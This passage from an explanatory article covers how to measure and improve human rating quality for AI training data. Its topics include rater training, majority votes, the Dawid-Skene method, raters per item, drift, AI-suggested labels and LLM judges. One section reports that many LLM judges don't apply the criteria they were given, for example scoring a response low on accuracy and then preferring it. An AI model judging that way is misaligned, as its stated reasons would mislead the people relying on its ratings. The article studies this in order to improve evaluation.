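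Chen and colleagues adopted this training based on what they saw in their trials, and didn't compare it with the old version in an experiment. It also didn't make workers reliable on hard cases. Those who had passed the quiz but hadn't discussed any questions with others answered only 67% of four difficult questions correctly. The quiz questions were deliberately simple, so passing showed that workers knew the rules and could apply them to clear cases. This still helps when investigating errors, because a rater who passed and later gets a clear case wrong has more likely had a lapse than misunderstood the rule.

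More training seems to make raters more consistent with each other. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which annotators agreed more the more intensively they had trained. But they would also agree more if the training had taught them all the same mistake, so a company also needs gold items to tell whether its training worked.

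### Feedback and argument during the work

An expert can review each finished batch and tell raters what they got wrong. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which prompt, specific feedback improved crowdworkers' work. The main drawback is the time this takes the expert, so Klie and colleagues consider detailed feedback more practical for small teams. If the feedback covers too few violations, it may also make raters more reluctant to flag violations.

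Raters can also correct each other. In the main experiment with Cicero, two workers who had answered a question differently discussed it in a chat window. In the comparison group, a worker saw one written argument for the opposing answer and could then reconsider. Discussion raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, and reconsidering raised it by 6.8. In a word-association game with seven to ten candidate answers, discussion raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%, though only 12 people took part.

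Discussion was much slower than reconsidering, averaging 225 seconds each time compared with 14. Each worker in the discussion group answered seven or eight questions and had about eight discussions, so they gained roughly one extra correct answer for every 22 minutes of discussion. Workers who reconsidered gained one for about every two and a half minutes they spent reconsidering. Part of the difference is time people spent waiting for their partner to reply.

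The benefit may also be limited to the questions that people discuss. On new questions, workers who had discussed earlier ones were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those who had reconsidered and 66.7% for those who had done neither, but these differences weren't statistically significant. Chen and colleagues recommend reserving argument for the hardest tasks and for high-stakes decisions. A company could use it to settle gold labels, since each one is used many times.

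### One score or several questions

A rater who gives one overall preference can let good layout outweigh a wrong dose without anyone noticing. If the rater instead answers a separate question for each rule, the company can weigh the answers itself. For the paracetamol pair, the rater would report which response gives the right dose, and the software would apply the rule that a response with a serious error loses.

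The rater can still tick "no errors" without looking anything up. A question such as "What is the adult daily limit, and where did you find it?" is harder to answer without checking. The answer also provides a record of the check, which an ordinary preference rating doesn't.

In a study by Hosking and colleagues, asking separate questions didn't stop crowdworkers from marking irrelevant answers as factually wrong, but people's overall scores tracked errors more closely when they had just checked for them. A controlled comparison would randomly assign half of the raters a checklist and the other half a single overall question, then count hits and false alarms on gold pairs in which tone and accuracy conflict.

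Both groups would need the same total time. Twelve questions at ten seconds each take two minutes, so a rater with a three-minute limit would have only one minute to read both responses and look up the dose. To save time, the software could show the dose question only when a response mentions a dose.

Redesigning a task can also reduce agreement between raters. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, compared two interfaces with six trained annotators at Google, who were paid a daily rate so they had no financial reason to rush. With the old interface, annotators picked the best of five summaries of an article. With the new one, they could highlight matching words in the article and the summaries, and they ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked. Agreement on the best summary fell from an average kappa of 0.59 to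 0.46.

The annotators had used the old interface for at least six months, and their agreement recovered to 0.52 in the last 100 annotations, so some of the fall was probably due to unfamiliarity. The ranking task was also harder, and because both changes came at once, we can't tell from the pilot how much each contributed. All six annotators said highlighting was useful, but one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people may praise a tool to please their employer, so a company should check how raters use a new form as well as ask them about it.

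Some projects ask raters to write a reason for each choice. In an experiment that Pradhan and colleagues describe, asking for reasons didn't by itself make crowdworkers more accurate. In another, workers became more accurate when they justified an answer and then reconsidered it after seeing an opposing argument, but spending the same money on extra labels helped more.

### What a majority vote can fix

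Extra labels help when raters make different mistakes. Suppose three raters judge an item independently and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

So three raters cut the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, at three times the cost.

If every rater has forgotten the same rule, and all of them get the same 10% of items wrong as a result, adding raters cannot lift accuracy above 90%. The table compares the two cases. Each rater is right 80% of the time in both, but in the last column half of each rater's errors come from the forgotten rule.

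| Raters per item | Majority accuracy, all errors independent | Majority accuracy, shared errors on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | Just under 90% |

When raters make the same errors, going from five raters to 11 more than doubles the cost and raises accuracy by about one percentage point. Pradhan and colleagues found a more extreme case in two of their less intuitive tasks. Workers who had seen only random examples were right about 42% of the time on ambiguous images, and the majority vote of nine workers was also wrong. In those tasks, adding a sentence to the instructions would have helped more than adding workers.

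Majority voting can catch fewer violations than a single rater when most raters miss them. If each of three raters independently catches 30% of wrong doses, a majority vote catches only 21.6%. If a single flag is enough, they catch 65.7%, but the false alarm rate rises from 5% for one rater to 14.3% for three, so an expert would have to review the flagged answers. For rare and dangerous errors, this approach may be a better use of three labels than a vote.

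Developers don't always think it's worth paying several people to label the same item. In an early RLHF project that Gooding and colleagues describe, labellers comparing summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. Using the most common choice of three labellers raised agreement to 77%, but the developers mostly collected one label per comparison so that they could label more comparisons.

### Weighing raters by their errors

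A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, estimates each rater's reliability and the true labels together. It doesn't require gold items but can use them.

The calculation usually starts by treating the majority label for each item as true. It then compares each rater's labels with these provisional answers to estimate how often the rater gives each label to each kind of item. With two labels, these estimates are a hit rate and a false alarm rate for each rater. Next, it uses the rates to recalculate the probability that each item is a violation, then re-estimates the rates from the new probabilities. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing.

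For a single item, the probability of a violation is

V / (V + A),

where V is the share of items that are violations, multiplied by each rater's chance of giving the label they gave if the item is a violation. A is the share of acceptable items, multiplied by each rater's chance of giving that label if the item is acceptable.

Suppose 10% of answers contain a violation. Rater 1 has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%, while raters 2 and 3 each have a hit rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Rater 1 flags an answer and the other two pass it. Then

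V = 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0441

and

A = 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0162.

The probability of a violation is about 73%, so the method labels the answer a violation even though most raters passed it. Raters 2 and 3 miss most violations, so their passing an answer is only weak evidence that it is acceptable.

The method needs enough labels from each rater to estimate these rates, and it assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Shared lapses break this assumption. If raters 2 and 3 never check doses and rater 1 does, the initial majority vote labels every wrong dose acceptable. Rater 1 then seems to raise many false alarms, and the calculation may give those flags less weight. Chen and colleagues warn that methods of this kind are likely to settle on the wrong answer when a large majority of workers is wrong. Gold items that contain wrong doses can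 prevent this, because their true labels are fixed in advance.

Klie and colleagues conclude from earlier comparisons that such methods can produce better labels than majority voting, but that voting is often hard to beat. They mention one project that tried both and got better results from majority voting.

### More items or more raters per item

With a budget of 1,000 labels, a company could have 1,000 answers judged by one rater each or 100 answers judged by ten raters each. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated this choice for comparisons between two AI models.

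The researchers based the simulation on real datasets in which several people had labelled each item. One simulated model gave each label with the same probability as the human raters did. The other did the same, but with random noise mixed in (30% in the main results). The researchers then looked for the smallest budget that could show a statistically significant difference between the models, trying between one and 500 raters per item.

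The answer depended mostly on how the models were scored. One score, accuracy, was the share of items on which a model's most common label matched the raters' most common label. Another, total variation, measured how far the model's distribution of labels was from the raters' distribution. If six out of ten raters call a comment toxic, a model does well on total variation if it labels the comment "toxic" about 60% of the time.

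| Dataset | Labels needed for accuracy | Raters per item | Labels needed for total variation | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive content, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, five labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

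One or two raters per item worked best for accuracy on four of the five datasets, but the best number for total variation was always far above ten. These numbers gave the clearest result at the smallest sufficient budget, so fewer raters might also have been enough.

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarises the study as showing that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that projects often need more than ten. This advice is for projects that want to capture the range of people's opinions. If a company only wants to know how often a model matches the majority label, the same study favours more items.

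The results for total variation also depend on using very few items. A company would test its models on about eight comments if it had 1,000 labels and used 120 raters per comment, and on only one tweet if it had 250 labels and used 240 raters per tweet. This works in the simulation because the worse model is a little worse on every item, so almost any item can reveal the difference. Real models may do well on most questions and fail badly on a few. If 5% of answers contain dangerous advice, a sample of eight has a 66% chance of containing none.

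Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try other kinds of noise or check their results with newly collected labels. The simulation also treats every label as a real opinion, so a careless click adds to the spread of labels just as a minority view does. A model could then score well by reproducing the carelessness.

In other studies too, the best number of ratings per item depends on the purpose. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations based on seven datasets and found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make comparisons between models more reproducible. But for ranking systems in the same order each time, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating *n* documents once each gave consistently more stable results than rating half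 as many twice each.

Most of these calculations also assume that each label comes from a different rater. But the same people usually judge many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took this into account and found that projects need larger budgets. The best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one comparison using the chatbot conversations, and from nine to 20 in another using the toxic comments. A company that gets all 1,000 labels from ten raters therefore learns less than it would if each label came from a different rater.

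### Keeping standards steady

Label quality can drift during a project even if it starts out good. Klie and colleagues recommend working in batches and checking each one before starting the next. If a batch falls short, the team can retrain raters, clarify the guideline or send the work back. Klie and colleagues caution that few studies have measured exactly how much their recommended practices improve quality, so the argument for remedies against drift is based mostly on reasoning about how drift works.

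Gold items can detect drift if the company uses comparable ones throughout the project, but it needs many of them. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 290 gold violations at the start and another 290 later. No single rater can judge that many without neglecting other work, but 20 raters could judge 15 each in each round. The results would show whether the team as a whole had drifted, but not which raters were responsible. The company would need fewer items if it repeated exactly the same ones, as long as raters didn't remember them.

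In a recalibration session, raters judge the same few difficult items separately, compare their answers and go over the rules they applied differently. An hour-long session for 20 raters takes as much time as rating 400 items at three minutes each. The session should include gold items, whose answers someone outside the team has settled, because raters who only discuss their differences may agree on a wrong reading. If the session changes how the team applies a rule, labels from before and after it follow different standards, and the company may have to relabel some earlier items.

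Showing raters items in random order keeps drift from biasing comparisons between models, though it doesn't prevent the drift itself. Suppose two models both fail on 20% of answers, and raters catch 80% of failures in the first half of a project and 70% in the second. If raters judge all of the first model's answers before the second's, the reported failure rates are 16% and 14%, and the second model wrongly looks better. If the answers are mixed, both rates are about 15%. Randomising takes almost no effort, but it means that rare kinds of item can't be deliberately spaced out so that raters don't forget them. It may also make raters slightly less consistent, since Scholer and colleagues' assessors were more consistent when they had just seen a similar document.

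### Does pushing for agreement erase real differences?

Clearer rules, discussion, voting and recalibration all tend to make raters' labels more alike. Critics object that some disagreement is worth keeping. If six of ten raters find one joke offensive and all ten find another offensive, a majority vote gives both jokes the same label. A model trained on those labels can't learn that many people saw nothing wrong with the first joke. If the four who disagreed come mostly from one community, the vote also removes that community's view.

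The usual reply is that tasks based on rules and tasks based on opinion need different treatment. If six out of ten raters say that a response gives the wrong dose of paracetamol, the other four have missed something, and correcting their labels loses no useful information. If the question is whether a joke is offensive, the company should keep the individual labels and recruit enough raters to see how opinions differ.

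This reply is convincing for clear cases, but many tasks involve both fact and judgement. In the paracetamol pair, the dose is a matter of fact, but how much it matters that response B leaves out cold remedies is partly a matter of judgement. A single preference combines the two. Separate questions would let the company correct the answers about the dose and keep the range of answers about the omission.

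Someone also has to decide which questions the guideline should settle. When Pradhan and colleagues asked for "toy dogs", some workers picked Chihuahuas and others picked stuffed animals. Both readings fit the words, so the correct one for that task depended on what the researchers intended. A company can likewise write a rule to settle which jokes count as offensive. Its raters will then agree more, but their agreement will show that they followed the rule, not that people share the company's view.

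Keeping raters' conflicting answers in the data makes careless ones harder to find, because almost any answer to a question of opinion could be sincere. Having raters judge some items twice can help distinguish a stable minority view from a careless answer.

### What published projects report

Klie and colleagues surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets to see how many projects take such steps. About half of the papers used human annotation, and the table gives the share of those that mentioned each practice. The shares for ways of settling on a final label cover only papers in which raters' labels could be combined.

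| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Measured agreement between annotators | 52% |
| Ran a pilot study | 22% |
| Trained annotators | 18% |
| Used a qualification test | 18% |
| Estimated the error rate of the labels | 18% |
| Included gold items | 9% |
| Gave annotators feedback | 8% |
| Settled labels by majority vote | 34% |
| Had a person settle them | 14% |
| Used a probabilistic method such as Dawid-Skene | 1% |
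| Didn't make clear how they settled labels | 46% |

Some projects surely trained their annotators without mentioning it, so the table shows only what papers report. Even so, the survey probably makes annotation practice look better than it usually is, because it covers popular datasets from leading conferences. One researcher labelled all the papers, in several rounds, so there is no measure of agreement between raters for the survey's own labels.

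A project's estimate of its own error rate can be badly wrong. TACRED is a dataset of relations between people, places and organisations. Its creators inspected 300 labels and estimated that about 6.7% were wrong, but other researchers later checked every label and put the figure at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues use this case to argue for larger samples, and recommend inspecting at least 500 items. However, the 95% Wilson interval for the original estimate is about 4% to 10%, so chance variation in a small sample is very unlikely to explain the gap. The two groups of inspectors probably applied different standards, or the first sample wasn't representative.

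A newer audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), covers 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting improved, but papers still often left out how annotators were trained, how closely they agreed and how the researchers settled disagreements. These omissions were especially common when people judged the output of AI models.

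Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an AI model to extract this information from the papers, and tested it against 72 tasks that people had labelled and discussed. The model's agreement with the final labels (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61) was about the same as agreement between two people (0.59). Both figures are low for questions about what a paper reports, perhaps partly because the papers describe their methods vaguely. The researchers estimate that the human labels cost about €6,300 in staff time, or nearly €90 per task.

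## Do AI suggestions make human raters more reliable?

A company can also try to reduce rating errors by giving raters an AI assistant. In the paracetamol case, the assistant could propose a label ("B better"), list possible faults ("response A's limit looks too high") or retrieve evidence, such as a health service's page on paracetamol, and leave the verdict to the rater. A proposed label is the quickest to use, but a rater can accept it without reading either response. With a list of possible faults, the rater knows where to look, but some of the faults may not exist. Retrieved evidence saves the rater some searching, but the rater still has to compare it with the two responses.

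### Why suggested labels raise agreement

People's answers tend to move towards a suggestion they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. If several raters see the same suggestion, they will agree more often even if none of them becomes more accurate.

Suppose each rater correctly judges whether an answer is acceptable 80% of the time, and the raters' errors are independent. Two raters then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of answers. Now suppose an AI model suggests a label for every answer. It is also right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the raters'. Each rater copies a random share of the suggestions and judges the other answers unaided.

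| Share of suggestions copied | Accuracy of each rater | Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of a majority vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 68% | 89.6% |
| Half | 80% | 76% | 84.8% |
| Nine in ten | 80% | 94% | 80.3% |

The three raters now make mostly the same mistakes, so agreement rises while the majority vote loses nearly all its advantage over a single rater. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn that studies that judged suggested labels by agreement may have overestimated the labels' quality for this reason. They also cite earlier research in which annotators' errors were more systematic when they corrected a program's output than when they worked alone. A model can learn such systematic errors.

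Time pressure probably makes this worse. Beck and colleagues mention an experiment in which people relied more on an AI system's suggestions when they had less time to decide.

### How people treat right and wrong suggestions

For their own experiment, Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker decided whether the statement was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from suppliers.) The researchers wrote the statements themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. The rules for which figures counted appeared at the bottom of every screen.

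The researchers randomly varied three things. Some workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. Half of the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they were in the most accurate 10%. The researchers then measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with an incorrect suggestion.

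Workers handled about two-thirds of these seven suggestions correctly. Rejecting every suggestion would have scored 57%, and accepting every one would have scored 43%.

How often workers caught a wrong suggestion depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of those with mistyped digits and about 77% of those that gave a real figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those where they had to apply one of the rules to see the error. They also rejected good suggestions. Only 21% of workers accepted one correct figure, which they could recognise as correct only if they knew that companies can count emissions from electricity in two ways.

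Workers were therefore much better at checking whether a figure matched the table than whether it followed the rules. They could read the rules at any time, so forgetting them is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers didn't test whether each worker understood the rules, so some of these errors may be misunderstandings rather than lapses.

Workers who had to type in a correct value rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The extra typing seems to have raised the workers' threshold for rejecting a suggestion without much effect on their ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, which signal detection theory calls sensitivity. A rating form that asks for a written reason only when the rater disagrees with the AI could have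 the same effect.

Workers' attitudes to AI made a clear difference, but the bonus and the first three suggestions did not. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who viewed it more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Sceptical workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on right ones, so errors didn't usually make them slow down. The experiment shows which wrong suggestions workers accept, but it had no group without suggestions, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better by finding the figures themselves.

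### When suggestions save time

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, did include such a group. Their 410 crowdworkers labelled quotations from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 quotations from New York discussions about Covid-19 and vaccination, and workers chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw labels proposed by the language model GPT-4, either listed under the quotation or already highlighted on the form.

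People who saw GPT-4's suggestions averaged 66 to 79 seconds per quotation, depending on the group, compared with 54 seconds for people without them. The assisted groups also had to say how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the extra time and could hide a small gain in speed.

The suggestions had a large effect on the labels. The overlap between the workers' final labels and GPT-4's was 40% without suggestions and 81–87% with them. Telling workers on the form that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. In the unaided group's results, four quotations had the label "Basing decisions on data", compared with 19 in the results of a group that saw GPT-4's list. Someone studying why people got vaccinated would have drawn different conclusions from the two groups' labels.

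Another possible reason, besides anchoring, is that people probably overlook some labels that apply when they have 20 to consider, and a suggestion may remind them. This happened with overlooked metaphors in the experiment by Beigman Klebanov and colleagues. Schroeder and colleagues didn't plant any false suggestions, so their results can't show how much people were recognising good labels and how much they were accepting whatever they saw. Workers passed simple comprehension checks about equally often with and without suggestions, so they hadn't stopped reading.

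*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) reports that suggestions clearly saved time in annotating grammar. Four annotators marked which other word each word in a Czech sentence depended on, and its grammatical function. They annotated half of the texts from scratch. The other half had pre-annotation, meaning that the annotators corrected the output of a parser, a program that analyses grammar. No annotator saw the same text twice.

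Annotators took almost 1.7 times as long to work from scratch as to work with a parser's output. When they had no other aids, they marked 94.5% of words correctly from scratch and 95.0% with the parser's output, a difference well within the margin of error. Their agreement on grammatical functions rose from a kappa of 0.96 from scratch to 0.99 with the parser's output.

The equal accuracy is unlikely to be the result of annotators copying the parser's errors. Each text had two annotations made from scratch and two made with the parser, and the people who set the guidelines settled every disagreement among the four. If both assisted annotators had missed a parser error, the annotations made from scratch would usually have exposed it.

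The parser had been right about more than 90% of words in earlier tests, so annotators had few errors to find. Entering a link and a function for every word was also slow, and each correct suggestion saved that work. Labelling a quotation mostly means reading it, which people had to do even with a suggestion. In the paracetamol comparison, choosing a label takes a second and looking up the dose takes a minute or more, so a suggested label can save a rater much time only if they skip the look-up.

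### Lists of possible faults

OpenAI has tried giving raters critiques in which a model lists possible faults and the rater decides which are real. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues presented a model that read a question and an answer and wrote a critique. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built on that model in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their model, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained by RLHF to comment on code.

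The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that they would know which faults a reviewer should find. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python then reviewed the code, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. The test was, if anything, harder for CriticGPT, because the contractors who inserted the bugs had tried to choose ones that a critic sometimes missed.

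The reviewers took a median of about 50 minutes per example, so a three-minute limit doesn't explain the bugs they missed. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the reviewers making fewer comments, not knowing particular software libraries, and facing some very difficult bugs. More time would do little to help a reviewer who doesn't know the library.

In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. They wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Contractors often deleted suggested comments, so they weren't simply approving the list.

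Critiques introduce a new risk, because a rater who believes in an invented bug may mark down good code. Longer critiques tended to mention more real bugs and more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues had other contractors from the same pool judge the quality of the reviews. They didn't test whether reading a critique makes raters more accurate or faster.

The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, and most of the affected tasks didn't involve code. This confirms that raters' mistakes had got into the training data, but without the number of items searched, we can't tell how common such mistakes were.

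### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared several kinds of help on a task much closer to checking a dose. Crowdworkers decided whether sentences from Gemini's answers were factually accurate. The researchers also built an AI rater that searched the web, quoted what it found, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. On all 1,918 sentences, the AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and individual crowdworkers 75.1%.

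The AI rater produced up to 50 usable verdicts on each sentence, and the researchers measured its confidence as the share of those verdicts that matched the most common one. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided crowdworkers was right 71.3% of the time. Human judgment could therefore improve accuracy most on these sentences.

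The researchers gave nine groups different parts of the AI rater's output and gave a tenth group no help. Only the group that saw search results with selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, was reliably more accurate on the 280 sentences than the unaided group (73.3% versus 69.3%).

When the AI rater's own verdict was correct, people who saw only its evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When its verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, which is no reliable difference. (The unaided figures don't quite fit together. Weighted by how often the AI rater was right, they give about 67% overall instead of 69.3%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain by a couple of points.)

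People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did better than unaided people when the AI rater was right, with about 84–86% accuracy, but significantly worse when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Telling people how confident the AI rater was didn't prevent the drop in accuracy when it was wrong. Showing them two opposing arguments did, but then they were no more accurate than unaided people even when the AI rater was right. They had a lot of text to read and may have ignored it.

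When the AI rater judged the sentences it was confident about and crowdworkers judged the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%. This rose to 91.3% when the crowdworkers were given evidence. Some of that gain may be due to practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

Practice did matter in a third round, when unaided crowdworkers were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI rater's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

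The crowdworkers may have improved partly because they took longer. They spent about 2.4 minutes on each rating in the first round (25 an hour) and 4.6 minutes in the third (13 an hour). The third-round figure averages assisted and unaided groups, so the extra time is only a possible explanation. Jain and colleagues also don't report a clean comparison of how long people took with and without help. A company can't conclude from these results that giving raters evidence would let it shorten the time limit.

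### Replacing the rater with a language model

If a language model rates more accurately than a typical crowdworker, a company may prefer to have the model apply the guideline instead. Such a model, known as an LLM judge, isn't affected by fatigue or time pressure, but it can still give the same item different ratings.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave three models the same items three times with the same instructions. In one test, the models compared conversations from two chatbots and chose the better one or declared a tie. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

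Qwen 3's rate is lower than the 68% of comparisons in which people chose the same side after three days, but it counts only cases where three verdicts matched, which is harder to achieve than two matching. If the other cases all split two against one, any two of Qwen 3's runs matched about 74% of the time on average. The tasks also differed, so these figures don't show whether models are more or less consistent than people.

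Haldar and Hockenmaier report that switching off sampling, the random element in how a model chooses its words, made models' verdicts perfectly consistent but no more accurate when they judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, but this was no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, so the evidence for real harm is thin. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

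All three models had publicly available weights, and the researchers didn't test the leading commercial models. Consistency also varied widely between models. On the summaries, Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3, so a company needs to test the model it uses.

An AI judge may be consistent and still not follow its guideline. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) compares judges' overall verdicts with their scores on each criterion, and reports that many widely used judges don't faithfully apply the scheme they have been given. In the paracetamol case, a judge could score response A low for accuracy and then prefer it anyway, which would look much like a human lapse.

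Raw agreement with human labels can hide such problems. Norman (2026) tested 21 judges, including models current in April 2026, on the same set of chatbot conversations. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement. A judge that matches people 75% of the time might therefore have a kappa of only about 0.4.

Google published advice on auditing LLM judges in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends running a judge several times on the same output, because large swings may mean the instructions are ambiguous. Google also recommends comparing the judge with human experts, using a chance-corrected score. It suggests using a separate judge for each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't affect the accuracy score, and comparing at least two different models.

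This is sensible, but agreement between two models has the same weakness as agreement between two raters. In the experiment with quotations, GPT-4's and Llama's labels were closer to each other than to those of unaided people. If two models both tend to rate long, confident answers highly, both would pass response A. Only the comparison with human experts who had checked the dose could reveal the mistake.

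### Testing a model on labels it helped to make

That comparison becomes circular if the human labels were based on the model's suggestions. In the earlier example, the model and the raters are each right 80% of the time. The model appears to be right only 68% of the time when it is tested against one unaided rater's labels, because some of those labels are wrong. If the rater copies half of the suggestions, the model appears to be right 84% of the time, and if the rater copies all of them, it appears to be right 100% of the time, though its actual accuracy is still 80%.

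Schroeder and colleagues measured this inflation with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. Part of the rise may be legitimate if the suggestions reminded people of labels they had overlooked, but the scores alone don't show how much.

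Spurthi Tallam, writing in the Hindustan Times, advises organisations that buy AI systems to ask whether reviewers judged the raw responses independently or saw a model's suggestions first. A company that wants to keep the suggestions can have raters record their own answer before seeing them, which can reduce over-reliance, according to evidence cited by Jain and colleagues. The company can also withhold suggestions on a random sample of items and use only those items to audit the model. Comparing the model's scores on the assisted and unassisted items would then show how much its suggestions had shifted raters' labels towards its own.
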